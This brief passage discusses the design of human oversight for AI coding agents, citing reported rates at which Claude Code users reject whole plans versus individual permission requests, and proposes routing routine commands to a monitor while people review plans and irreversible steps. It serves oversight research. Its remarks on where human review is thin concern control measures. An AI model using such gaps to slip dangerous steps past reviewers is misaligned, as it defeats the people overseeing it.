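How many decisions reviewers face matters as much as who they are. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous steps. It does suggest that they still read what they are approving when requests are larger and less frequent. An operator could leave routine commands to the monitor and have people review only plans and irreversible steps. Nobody has yet planted dangerous steps in such plans to measure how many reviewers catch.
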